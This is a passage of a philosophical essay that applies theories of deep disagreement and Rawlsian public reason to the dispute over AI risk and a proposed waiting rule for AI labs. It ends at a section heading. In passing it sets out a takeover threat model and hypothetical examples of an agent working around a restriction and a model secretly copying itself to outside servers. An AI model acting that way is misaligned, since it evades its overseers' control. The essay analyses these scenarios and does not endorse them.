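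People on both sides doubt the claim "Advanced AI will escape our control" and give reasons for and against it, which makes it unlike "Here is one hand". If the AI dispute has hinges, they are more likely to be methods, such as a rule about how far to trust a theoretical argument. The philosopher Michael Lynch defines deep disagreement in a way that fits methods. The parties want to know the same thing, such as the age of the Earth, but they trust different methods, which can give incompatible answers. They accept no further principle that would decide between the methods, and each can defend their own only by relying on it. The usual example is a geologist arguing with a creationist who trusts scripture over fossils. Lynch's conditions are strict enough to serve as a test of the standards disputed in the case of AI.

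### Three replies

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman replies that Fogelin overlooked one way for disagreements to end, which is for both sides to suspend judgment. Feldman imagines two fans who disagree about who won the 1955 World Series and find that two equally good encyclopedias name different winners. Both fans should suspend judgment, which would resolve their disagreement but not the issue. Feldman thinks the same holds for framework propositions. A person's evidence on whether groups have moral claims is favorable, unfavorable or neutral, and if it is neutral, people on both sides should stop claiming to know.

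Feldman's solution of suspending judgment works for baseball, but it would not help Congress much with Amodei's waiting rule. If members suspend judgment about the danger and pass nothing, the companies go ahead, just as they would if everyone were sure that AI was safe. The dispute about facts would become one about the burden of proof. Two senators who both say "I don't know" can still vote on opposite sides, because one thinks the companies should have to prove safety and the other thinks the government should have to prove danger.

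Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, makes the related complaint that two people who both give up their opinions have reached a consensus, but one without content. She would count a dispute as substantially resolved only if the parties came to share the propositions that matter to it, and she calls an argument productive if it increases their common ground. Increased common ground is a better measure for politics, because people can base a decision on what they share, and it allows for partial success. Henderson also reads Fogelin as making a practical claim, that argument gets harder as common ground shrinks and may eventually become hopeless. That is more believable than the claim that argument is impossible in principle. But she cites Andrew Lugg's point that people can also change minds without starting from neutral ground, by exposing hidden weaknesses in an opponent's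 view, as Douglass did.

Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, would drop the concept. Fogelin invented the term, Melchior argues, so philosophers have no ordinary idea of deep disagreement to analyze. They have applied the term to disputes about hinges, methods, and profound subjects such as abortion, which differ in whether reason can settle them. Suspending judgment may be right when two philosophers disagree about quotas, but a geologist shouldn't stop believing that the Earth is old because a creationist rejects it. (Feldman could agree, since the evidence about the Earth's age is not neutral.) Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two incompatible ideas of deep disagreement in Fogelin's essay. In one, certain beliefs cannot be justified or refuted. In the other, whole systems of belief conflict, and although every belief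 in them could in principle be justified, each side's reasons are unacceptable to the other.

Melchior is right that calling a dispute deep explains little until one knows what kind of dispute it is. Most people who call the AI debate deep mean that the sides have conflicting systems of thought.

### Two worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor made this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They wrote that the camps differ in their worldviews and in how they form beliefs, and that evidence is unlikely to resolve these differences. Two weeks earlier, a group including Alexander, Lifland and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon far surpasses people.

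In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor explained the difficulty more fully in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that a worldview bundles assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, ways of finding things out, predictions and perhaps values, and that these parts reinforce one another. Central to their own worldview is the belief that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when a laboratory develops it, which gives institutions time to respond. The *AI 2027* team often asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. They are then asked about 2035 or 2045, and their failure to supply a scenario counts against them. But they think writing such scenarios makes sense only for someone who already expects AI to transform the world by some date.

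Alexander had replied to the April essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor thought he mostly talked past them, because the cruxes (questions whose answers would change a person's view) he identified were not theirs. The main one was recursive self-improvement, or AI building its own successors. Alexander expects this within two to ten years and was surprised that they barely mentioned it. They replied that they had said little because the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, in laws, organizations and the pace of experiments, so a better design would not remove them.

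Although that sounds like a clash of frameworks, they admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Both camps would therefore count at least one event as evidence for the same side. They also report that they had eight to ten moderated conversations with opponents over the previous year, which went well because people could ask stupid questions before anyone published the result, and that they were working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors. Talking instead of writing would help much more if the camps had misunderstood each other than if they had no common standards of evidence.

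### Can AI far outdo people at forecasting?

Narayanan and Kapoor best illustrate the problem with two predictions from their April essay. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that a machine wins at chess because it can do vastly more computation, but that forecasting doesn't reward computation in that way. Much of the error in forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves, and good teams have already removed most of the remaining error.

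Alexander agreed that some error is unavoidable but saw no reason to assume that the best people had reached the limit. That would be like concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest runner can't. Human forecasting has also kept improving. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified "superforecasters", and around 2015 the website Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander argued that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. He added that evolution on the African savanna had never selected people for success in forecasting contests.

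Narayanan and Kapoor found Alexander's point about evolution baffling. By human ability they mean what people can do with their tools, including AI, and they had spent a section of their essay arguing that biology does not determine it. They asked whether Alexander thought they believed a time traveler from the savanna could predict elections. After reading his reply several times, they still could not work out where exactly they disagreed with him.

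Much of this disagreement is a misunderstanding about the word "human". Both sides expect people's forecasts to improve as their tools do. They still disagree about whether, at a given date, an AI working alone would beat a trained team with simple tools by a wide margin. A tournament could answer that. Both would forecast the same few hundred events, and the judges would compare their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The two sides would first have to agree on how big a lead is "meaningful" and which tools are "simple", since a team that could consult the AI itself would seldom lose to it by much. But if they can negotiate these rules, they share a framework. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* already describes the two predictions as falsified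 or soon to be. Persuasion would be harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into ruining themselves, and the judges would need to agree on what a person's interests are.

The claim about worldviews is stronger once the results are in. Arroyo recalls the physicist Pierre Duhem's observation that a failed experiment shows that something in a theory is wrong but not which part. Narayanan and Kapoor could lose the tournament and still hold that hospitals and courts will adopt AI slowly, because they never based that claim on the limits of forecasting. Alexander might see the same result as evidence against their whole outlook. Both sides would agree on the evidence but disagree about how many of Narayanan and Kapoor's views it undermined. People can limit this problem by saying beforehand what a result would change. The footnote about recursive self-improvement is a small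 example.

### How much weight a long argument deserves

Many people concerned about AI base their belief that it could destroy humanity on an argument with several steps. The argument is that AI will automate AI research, that this will produce systems far more capable than people, that some of those systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will fail to stop them. In their April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The same clash appeared in an adversarial collaboration, a study in which forecasters from both camps worked together to find out why they disagreed.

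Part of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%, for all four. Someone who gives each step 20% gets 0.16%, which is 256 times lower. Both use the same method but disagree about how likely each step is.

The dispute over standards begins when a person can't find the faulty step and still doesn't believe the conclusion. Suppose that the argument, taken at face value, implies a 40% chance of catastrophe, and that experience with new technologies suggests 0.1%. A person who trusts such arguments half the time might average the two and get about 20%. One who trusts them one time in a hundred gets

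0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%.

These numbers are invented, but the approach is reasonable. A clever argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed, and how much to discount it depends on how often similar arguments have turned out to be wrong. That question is about a track record, so it does not meet Lynch's conditions. People on both sides want accurate beliefs and would accept that a method with a better record deserves more trust.

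Alexander offers the early days of COVID-19 as a test. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. The "growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" distrusted mathematical arguments, noted that the world usually changes slowly, and thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't say why. The growthers were right, but one case doesn't show how often their approach is right, and Alexander himself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm.

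Scoring many such cases would help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose that 100 new diseases cause alarm and three become pandemics. A forecaster who always says 30% gets a Brier score of 0.102. One who always says 1% gets 0.0295, and one who always says 3%, which is exactly right, gets 0.0291. The scores clearly separate the 30% forecast from the other two but barely distinguish 1% from 3%, although a government might reasonably spend three times as much on the larger risk. The forecaster who said 1% would also score very well despite having given each of the three pandemics only a 1% chance. There will never be a list of human extinctions to score, so forecasters can test the method only on other subjects or on earlier steps of the argument, such as whether AI automates AI research.

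Neither camp is entirely consistent about long arguments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan warn that restricting dangerous models would lead to restrictions on open models, then to licenses, and perhaps to permanent government power over what people may build and publish. This is also a multi-step argument about something that has not happened. They support it with precedents, but one partly counts against it, because the American government restricted encryption software and courts and presidents later lifted the restrictions. Those in the other camp who are moved by the four steps to catastrophe should consider the steps to permanent government control just as patiently.

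### Which past events to compare

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. For AI, they write, there is neither a precise model nor a useful reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to give a frequency. Yet they compare AI with electricity and the internet to argue that its effects will come slowly. They can reply that they use these cases to learn how technology spreads, not to compute a probability. That distinction is fair, but their argument still depends on AI being similar enough to those technologies, and people worried about AI risk can ask why history should tell us how quickly AI's effects will arrive but not how dangerous they will be.

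Their example of a risk that isn't speculative is nuclear war, which an analyst might put at 10% in the next decade. Alexander replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Forecasters could use the historical rate of one nuclear conflict in about 80 years, but nobody would stick to it if a president announced an attack on television. Alexander grants that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is one of degree. He seems right, because if wide disagreement among forecasters rules out using probabilities for AI, it should at least weaken the case for using them for nuclear war.

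The two sides also choose different comparisons for how fast AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them practice on public roads without limit. This suggests that the real world slows any learner down. Alexander points to teenagers, who learn to drive in months, which suggests instead that the machines of the time were bad at learning. Engineers can test which explanation is closer to the truth by measuring how much driving each new system needs.

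Sometimes the sides differ only in the figures they cite. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys probably differed in their questions and in the doctors they sampled, and a better survey could replace both. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that, as more evidence about adoption comes out, each side grows more certain of its own reading. This looks as if each side is interpreting the evidence through its own framework, but it could also happen because one side counts the people who have tried AI and the other counts the hours they spend on it, in which case both could be right.

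The choice of reference class comes closer to meeting Lynch's conditions than anything else in the dispute. Someone who compares AI with electricity and someone who compares it with a new species could try to settle the matter by asking which kind of comparison has predicted best in the past. But they would first have to decide which past cases resemble this one, which is the question they started with. They can partly avoid this circularity by each writing down in advance what their comparison implies for the next year or two. The person who chose electricity would predict slow changes in how companies work. But the person who chose a new species may predict nothing unusual until AI passes some threshold, in which case an uneventful year would not show which comparison is better.

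### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when neither can prove its case. In their April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor place it mainly on the government, arguing that it should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say many opponents of California's AI safety bill had no financial interest in defeating it and objected because the case for it would convince only people who already shared its premises. Alexander thinks this gets caution backwards, and accuses them of assuming that enough uncertainty justifies acting as if AI were certainly safe.

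In 2025 the disagreement turned to "evidence-based" AI policy. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They wanted the first AI rules to help produce the missing evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence as the basis for policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, but they too wanted policy to help produce evidence faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had also recommended "evidence-seeking policies", such as monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. So all of them could support rules that make companies disclose more. They disagree more about what a government should do before the evidence arrives.

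A record of accurate forecasts can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because a burden of proof is not a belief about the world. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one, not because most defendants are innocent. Legislators can learn from history how often governments have acted too early, as with encryption, or too late, as with tobacco, but not how many useful products are worth delaying to prevent one disaster. At that point the dispute about evidence becomes the moral dispute about how much risk is too much.

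Still, people who disagree about the burden of proof may agree on what increases it. Kapoor and Narayanan say in their 2026 essay that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it rests on harms that have not yet occurred, if it falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses the normal process of making law. Amodei's waiting rule meets only the first of these conditions, because a company whose model built a dangerous successor would be directly responsible for it, and Congress would pass the rule as an ordinary law. By their own criteria, the rule needs less justification than an emergency order against releasing models that criminals might misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan could still object that less restrictive remedies are available, and Amodei would have to show that those remedies were not enough.

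Neither side always puts the burden of proof in the same place. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies should not allow AI developers to scale up experiments on people and organizations rapidly, so here they want caution before anyone has proved harm. They can say that the dangers of careless experiments are well known. The concerned want proof that a powerful model is safe before a company builds it, but few of them ask for the same proof about the authority that would enforce an international pause. They can reply that people can reform a bad institution but could not recover from extinction. That reply depends on whether such an authority would give up its power, and on that question they have only a theoretical argument and some disputed comparisons.

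## The view that reasonable people share standards and still disagree

Lifland wants the government to be able to block dangerous AI models, although he sees "many huge problems" with giving it that power. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, grant that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they prefer to rely on other defenses. Each side accepts the other's main argument as a reason but gives more weight to something else, which people with no common standards would not do.

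In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls listed what he called the burdens of judgment, which are causes of disagreement that can persist among people who reason competently and in good faith. He mainly wanted to explain why free societies never agree about religion or the good life, but the same causes apply to disputes over AI policy.

### The six burdens

The list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* summarizes, starts with complex and conflicting evidence. Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this puts off dangerous AI by only two or three days. In their model, the company's 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.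 One careful reader might trust the model because it corrects the natural assumption that the longer delay would achieve more, and another might distrust it because the result looks odd.

People who agree about which considerations matter can still weigh them differently, as Lifland does with the danger of an overbearing government and Kapoor and Narayanan do with the danger of a careless company.

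Rawls also pointed out that our concepts are vague and that hard cases strain them. Amodei's waiting rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. Suppose a company's model improves by 2% a week on some agreed scale. No weekly version is significantly better than the last, but after a year the model is 2.8 times as good. Two legislators could both favor the rule but disagree about whether the company ever had to wait.

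People's life experience affects how they read evidence and weigh values. In his September essay, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. Even with that history, he wants to slow AI down, so experience doesn't dictate a conclusion, but it probably makes the harm of delay more vivid to him than to most people. Kapoor and Narayanan recall a programmer whom the American government investigated for releasing encryption software. That programmer might be just as alert to what an agency could do with the power to extend a delay.

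Some questions are hard because different kinds of moral consideration support each side. Restricting a model that can find flaws in software may stop criminals from using it, but it also takes a useful tool away from many people who have done nothing wrong. Preventing harm and treating the innocent fairly are both good reasons, but they can't be measured in the same units, and even one person can be unsure how to weigh them against each other.

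The last burden is that no institution can make room for every value. Amodei wants the government to block unsafe models only through a well-defined process, so that officials can't act arbitrarily or in secret. But a process with hearings and appeals would be slow, and a dangerous model might do harm in the meantime. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam overlooks the process Amodei asks for, but he is right that someone has to oversee those officials, and each additional check slows them down.

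### How small differences become opposite conclusions

Two people can disagree completely about the waiting rule without being far apart on anything that goes into it. About 15 million people die in 90 days. Suppose that Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills all 8 billion of us at 3%, thinks a 90-day wait would remove 3% of that chance, and expects advanced AI to prevent 10% of ordinary deaths once it arrives. Ben's figures are 1%, 1% and 30%. If the wait postpones the benefits by the full 90 days, their sums are:

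- Ana: the wait saves 8 billion × 0.03 × 0.03 = 7.2 million lives and costs 15 million × 0.10 = 1.5 million.
- Ben: the wait saves 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.8 million lives and costs 15 million × 0.30 = 4.5 million.

The figures are invented, but a threefold difference between two forecasts about a new technology would not be surprising. Ana finds that waiting saves almost five lives for each death it causes, while Ben finds that it causes more than five deaths for each life it saves. Both use the same method, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

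More evidence would bring Ana and Ben closer to agreement, and a careful law could define "significantly greater". Neither would do much about differences in how people weigh values or in the lives they have led. So if Rawls's explanation is right, the disputes will narrow as evidence comes in but not disappear.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay about estimates of AI extinction, denies that the disagreement is reasonable in this way. The estimates run from Andreessen's 0% to the 95% or more given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger. If cardiologists with the same scans and the same training disagreed that much about a patient, we would suspect that some of them were incompetent. But cardiologists see what happens to their patients, so a gap that large would mean that someone had ignored years of feedback. *Not Even Wrong* itself complains that extinction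 estimates get no such feedback. If that is right, we should expect competent people to disagree widely. The burdens explain a gap between 1% and 20% better than one between 0% and 99%, since a person who accepts that equally careful people disagree has little reason to be almost certain.

### What public reason asks of a lawmaker

Rawls drew the political conclusion that if you could reject my view without making a mistake, my being convinced of it is not enough to justify forcing it on you. *Burdens of judgment* (2015), an entry in a reference book on Rawls, explains that accepting the burdens helps people resist the temptation to think otherwise. They commit instead to looking for standards that people with different outlooks can accept.

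Public reason is the requirement that binding rules be justifiable to everyone they bind. A rule can meet it without everyone's consent, because a person may vote against a rule whose justification they could reasonably accept. Even a true justification fails the requirement if it depends on a doctrine that reasonable people reject. Rawls called people reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them when others do, and if they accept the burdens of judgment and their consequences.

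Rawls thought citizens have a moral, not legal, duty to be able to explain their votes on fundamental matters in terms of shared political values. He called this the duty of civility, and it falls most heavily on judges, officials and candidates. Suppose a senator supports the waiting rule because she believes God put human beings, not machines, in charge of the Earth. In Rawls's later version of the duty, she may say so in the Senate as long as she also gives, in due course, reasons her atheist colleagues could accept, such as protecting people's lives. A utilitarian senator who wants to maximize the total happiness of everyone who will ever live has the same duty, because utilitarianism is also a controversial doctrine.

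Rawls's standard differs from the one in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026), where a rule is legitimate if the people living under it believe that those in power exercise that power rightfully. A rule's popularity does not determine whether it passes Rawls's test.

Rawls applied the test only to constitutional essentials, such as basic liberties, and to basic questions of justice. A law about how long a company must wait before using a product seems more ordinary. However, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the Constitution significantly limits how far the government could license models or classify AI research, partly because of the First Amendment. A rule about what researchers may do with a model comes close enough to those basic liberties that its supporters should be ready to meet the test. Other philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, would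 apply the test to every law.

### Quong's distinction

Critics have asked why Rawls lets people argue in public from disputed views about justice but not from disputed views about religion. Quong answers in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) by separating justificatory disagreements, in which people share premises but disagree about what follows from them, from foundational disagreements, in which they do not share the premises. For example, two judges who both value a free press and a fair trial may disagree about whether newspapers should be allowed to name a suspect. A believer and an atheist who disagree about whether working on Sunday is a sin have no shared premise to argue from. Quong thinks this difference matters for coercion, because the judge who loses can still see that the other acted on values they both hold, while an atheist who has to close his shop on Sundays is being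 coerced on the basis of a belief he does not share.

The dispute over the waiting rule looks mostly justificatory by this distinction, since even people who disagree about a one in 10,000 risk usually accept that safety and liberty both matter. The exceptions are people whose argument depends on one complete moral theory, such as a utilitarian who thinks the happiness of future generations outweighs everything else.

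But Quong's distinction is about shared values, and it helps less when people describe the same events differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses work by Gerald Gaus and Ryan Muldoon on this problem. For instance, people may all think gratuitous harm is wrong but disagree about whether hate speech is a harm. Similarly, two engineers may agree that nobody should lose control of an AI system, but when an agent works around a restriction, one may see the start of a loss of control and the other a bug.

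### The waiting rule under consensus and convergence

Philosophers disagree about whether people have to share the reasons for a rule or only have to accept the rule. The consensus version of public reason requires shared reasons. Jürgen Habermas seems to have wanted everyone to accept a rule for identical reasons. Rawls let people accept it for different reasons, provided that each recognized the others' reasons as good ones. For example, Ana may support a law because it protects lives, and Ben because it protects competition.

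Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend the convergence version, in which each person may accept a rule for their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares it to a trade. If I swap my apples for your bananas, we both have reason to accept the deal, though our reasons differ and I may not understand yours. On this view, a coercive law is justified if and only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason counts only if it makes sense by the standards of the person who holds it.

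The two versions allow different arguments about the waiting rule:

| Argument | Consensus | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| The wait protects people who never agreed to be put at risk | Allowed | Allowed |
| The wait may delay medical treatments | Allowed | Allowed |
| Officials may abuse the power to extend the wait | Allowed | Allowed |
| The wait maximizes the total happiness of present and future people | Not allowed, because it depends on utilitarianism | Counts for utilitarians |
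| People should go on understanding their own science, because that is part of a good life | Not allowed, because it depends on a view of the good life | Counts for people who hold that view |
| Any limit on peaceful business violates a natural right | Not allowed, because it depends on a disputed theory of rights | Counts as an objection for people who hold that theory |

The rule fails Habermas's strict consensus test because Bannon and Lifland would support a slower pace for different reasons, Bannon largely to protect jobs and Lifland to prevent the loss of human control. The rule's values meet Rawls's looser standard, since any reasonable person can see the point of protecting lives. But the rule also depends on a factual claim, that AI may soon build its own successors and that this would be dangerous. If public argument may rely on that claim, the rule passes Rawls's test, although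 a decision to reject the rule might pass too.

The rule does worse under convergence, even though Bannon's reasons and Lifland's can then both count. Every member of the public must have sufficient reason to endorse the law, so one reasonable person with a good enough objection can defeat it. Critics say that with so many possible vetoes, hardly any law would survive. Gaus replies that people compare a law with having no law on the subject, rather than with the law they would most like. For example, a driver who would prefer to keep left still accepts a rule to keep right, because having no rule would be worse.

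That reply works for traffic, but it doesn't work for someone who thinks AI poses almost no danger, because that person's first choice is to have no waiting rule. Gaus asks what people would believe after a respectable amount of good reasoning, and Andreessen might then raise his estimate of the risk from 0% to one in a million. But on the assumptions used earlier, a wait has to lower the risk by about one in 5,000 to make up for the delayed benefits, so he would still have reason to object. The rule as Amodei drafted it therefore fails under convergence.

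A different draft might do better if it started the waiting period only once outside evaluators found that a model could do most of a company's research unaided. A skeptic who thinks that won't happen for decades would expect the rule to do almost no harm. Congress could answer part of Le Pogam's objection by requiring a new vote to extend the wait. People who object to any such agency on principle could still refuse, but the skeptics' objection would no longer be about delayed cures.

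Quong objects that convergence itself encourages insincerity. If Lifland tried to win over Bannon's supporters by talking about jobs, he would be offering them an argument that did not move him. Vallier's side can answer that this is dishonest only if Lifland hides it, and he could say openly that jobs are their reason and not his.

### When the science is controversial

Rawls wanted citizens who argue publicly about fundamental matters to limit their factual claims to "plain truths now widely accepted" and the uncontroversial conclusions of science. He would have excluded elaborate economic theories if people disputed them. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are highly controversial, so his standard would exclude them too.

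Narayanan and Kapoor used a similar standard to argue against AI restrictions in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They wrote that anyone who predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would have to show some evidence. Likewise, a government that asks people to give up open models (models anyone can download) because of a forecast has to be able to explain the forecast to them. Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could do that for extinction caused by AI, so governments should reject policies that restrict AI development. If they are right, the waiting rule loses its main support.

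The case against the rule also depends on controversial forecasts. The same essay said that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk of extinction, and a reader asked how anyone could know that if such forecasts were so unreliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls the gradual future it describes a median outcome and admits that it can't be certain of it. The harm from waiting is no better established. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, which would make delay look harmful, but that forecast is contested too. If we strictly apply Rawls's limit, neither Ana nor Ben can use these forecasts, so neither can finish weighing the rule's benefits against its harms.

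If neither case is admissible, Congress still needs a default. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict people, and many liberal philosophers agree. Joel Feinberg, for example, thought that liberty should be the norm and that coercion always needs a special justification. Under that default, Congress would not pass a law restricting AI.

A neutral judge would find it hard to accept this default as obvious, however, because according to the argument from consent, exposing people to a risk is itself doing something to them. Defenders of the default can reply that nobody has established that AI companies are imposing such a risk. That is true, but whether it justifies the default depends on who has the burden of proof, and reasonable people disagree about that too.

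Some philosophers suggest postponing a decision when public reason gives no answer. That has the same drawback as Feldman's advice to suspend judgment, because the companies would carry on in the meantime. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, warns that delay has its own risks. Supporters of waiting can also say that they are the ones postponing the decision.

The strict limit seems to exclude too much. Governments set interest rates and plan for epidemics while experts disagree, and they could do neither if they had to wait for the controversy to end. Rawls could allow for this, because he meant the limit for fundamental questions. For other laws, a more workable standard is what philosophers call accessibility. A reason is accessible if people can assess it by common standards, even if they don't all accept it. A test of how much research a model can do unaided, each step of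 the argument that AI may escape human control, and the history of encryption controls all meet this standard. A bare statement that the chance of extinction is 15% does not, because nobody else can examine how the speaker arrived at it.

On this reading, both sides may make their case, but they must show how they reached their forecasts. Some people who study existential risk also want this. *An Anthology of Global Risk* includes a complaint that the field uses hard-to-justify methods and a recommendation that its scholars openly acknowledge their moral and empirical assumptions.

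Even if we exclude every contested forecast, nobody can rule out a catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute essay is hostile to extinction estimates, but it says that Andreessen's 0% cannot be right. The mere possibility of catastrophe can't justify much, because nobody can rule out an alien invasion either. But recent AI models have given people more reason to worry than aliens have, and the essay notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability. They do this partly by choosing cheap, reversible measures. The default should therefore be somewhere between doing nothing and stopping AI. A short wait that expires unless Congress renews it would fit. A pause of many years would not, and its supporters would have to rely on the contested forecasts to justify it.

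### Objections to public reason

The most common objection is that public reason leaves too much undecided, because the shared reasons sometimes support no answer and sometimes support several. The waiting rule looks like the second kind of case, since a legislator could defend either a yes or a no with reasons that everyone recognizes. Defenders of public reason think a fair procedure, such as a vote, should then choose among the acceptable answers, so they don't see this as a failure. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that public reason can guide how Congress argues about the rule without settling whether Congress should pass it.

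Future generations are a harder case, because most theorists leave them out of the public to whom laws must be justifiable. Many people worried about AI risk think the loss of those generations would be the worst thing about extinction. They can still make a strong public argument based on the risk to the 8 billion people alive now, but it will support less drastic measures than their own argument, which also counts future generations.

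Other critics suspect that Rawls defined "reasonable" to get the result he wanted. Joseph Raz and David Enoch make a version of this objection. They argue that if the public consists of people as they are, with their prejudices, almost no rule will be acceptable to everyone. If the philosopher first corrects people's errors, the rule is acceptable only to imaginary people, and the philosopher might as well call it correct without appealing to agreement. Some defenders answer that moderate correction avoids both problems. Others point out that "unreasonable" is a technical term and that the people it describes keep their rights.

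Rawls's own version survives this objection fairly well in the case of AI. To count as reasonable, a person has to offer fair terms and accept the burdens of judgment, but does not have to hold any particular view about the chance of catastrophe. Gaus's version has more trouble because his test depends on what Andreessen or Yudkowsky would believe after reasoning well for a while, and nobody can say what that is without taking a side in the dispute.

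MacIntyre, who thought that modern moral premises have no shared standard for weighing them against each other, made a more basic objection in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* He argued that liberalism set out to find principles that any rational person could accept, whatever their tradition, and became one more tradition. On his view, its neutrality is a way of making everyone else argue on liberal terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply to such charges, that public reason excludes secular doctrines such as utilitarianism as well as religious ones. This shows that the exclusions are not simply aimed at believers, but not that they are neutral. Rawls conceded part of MacIntyre's point, because he took his political values from the culture of constitutional democracies.

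The concession matters little within American politics, because Sacks, Amodei and Sanders all argue as members of that culture. It matters more when the presumption of liberty decides a case that the evidence leaves open, since that presumption is distinctively liberal. It matters most for the treaty with China that Lifland wants. The fact that a rule follows from a democracy's public culture gives Chinese officials no reason to accept it. Each government might still have sufficient reasons of its own to sign, which would count as a justification on the convergence view but not on the consensus view.

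## The view that the disputes are about forecasts, which evidence can settle

A more hopeful view than Rawls's is that disputes over AI are mostly about what will happen. None of the camps wants humanity to die out, and they all accept the same rules for reasoning from evidence, but they disagree about probabilities. Andreessen puts the chance of extinction at 0%, while Yudkowsky puts it at 95% or more. If new evidence led them to similar estimates, many of their policy disagreements might disappear too.

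The two sides seem to disagree less about values than about probabilities. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, notes that the divisions persist even though both sides want to avoid a catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which one skeptic wrote that people on the skeptical side would consider even a 1% risk high. Someone who thinks that and still opposes slowing AI down probably believes the risk is much lower than 1%.

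But people who share values and rules of reasoning can still disagree widely for a long time. How long depends on how evidence changes their beliefs, and the mathematics of that is well understood.

### Bayes's rule in odds form

The standard rule for revising a belief is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman of the 18th century. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. To take account of new evidence, one multiplies:

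new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose researchers catch a leading model secretly copying itself to another company's servers. If you think there was a 50% chance of seeing this in a world headed for an AI catastrophe and a 5% chance in a world that isn't, the ratio is 10. Multiplying prior odds of 0.25 by 10 gives 2.5, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 71%. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

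Ratios multiply, so three pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000, but only if the pieces are independent. If three laboratories find the same fault in the same model, they have learned little more than one would have.

### Why the gap can grow when people share every standard

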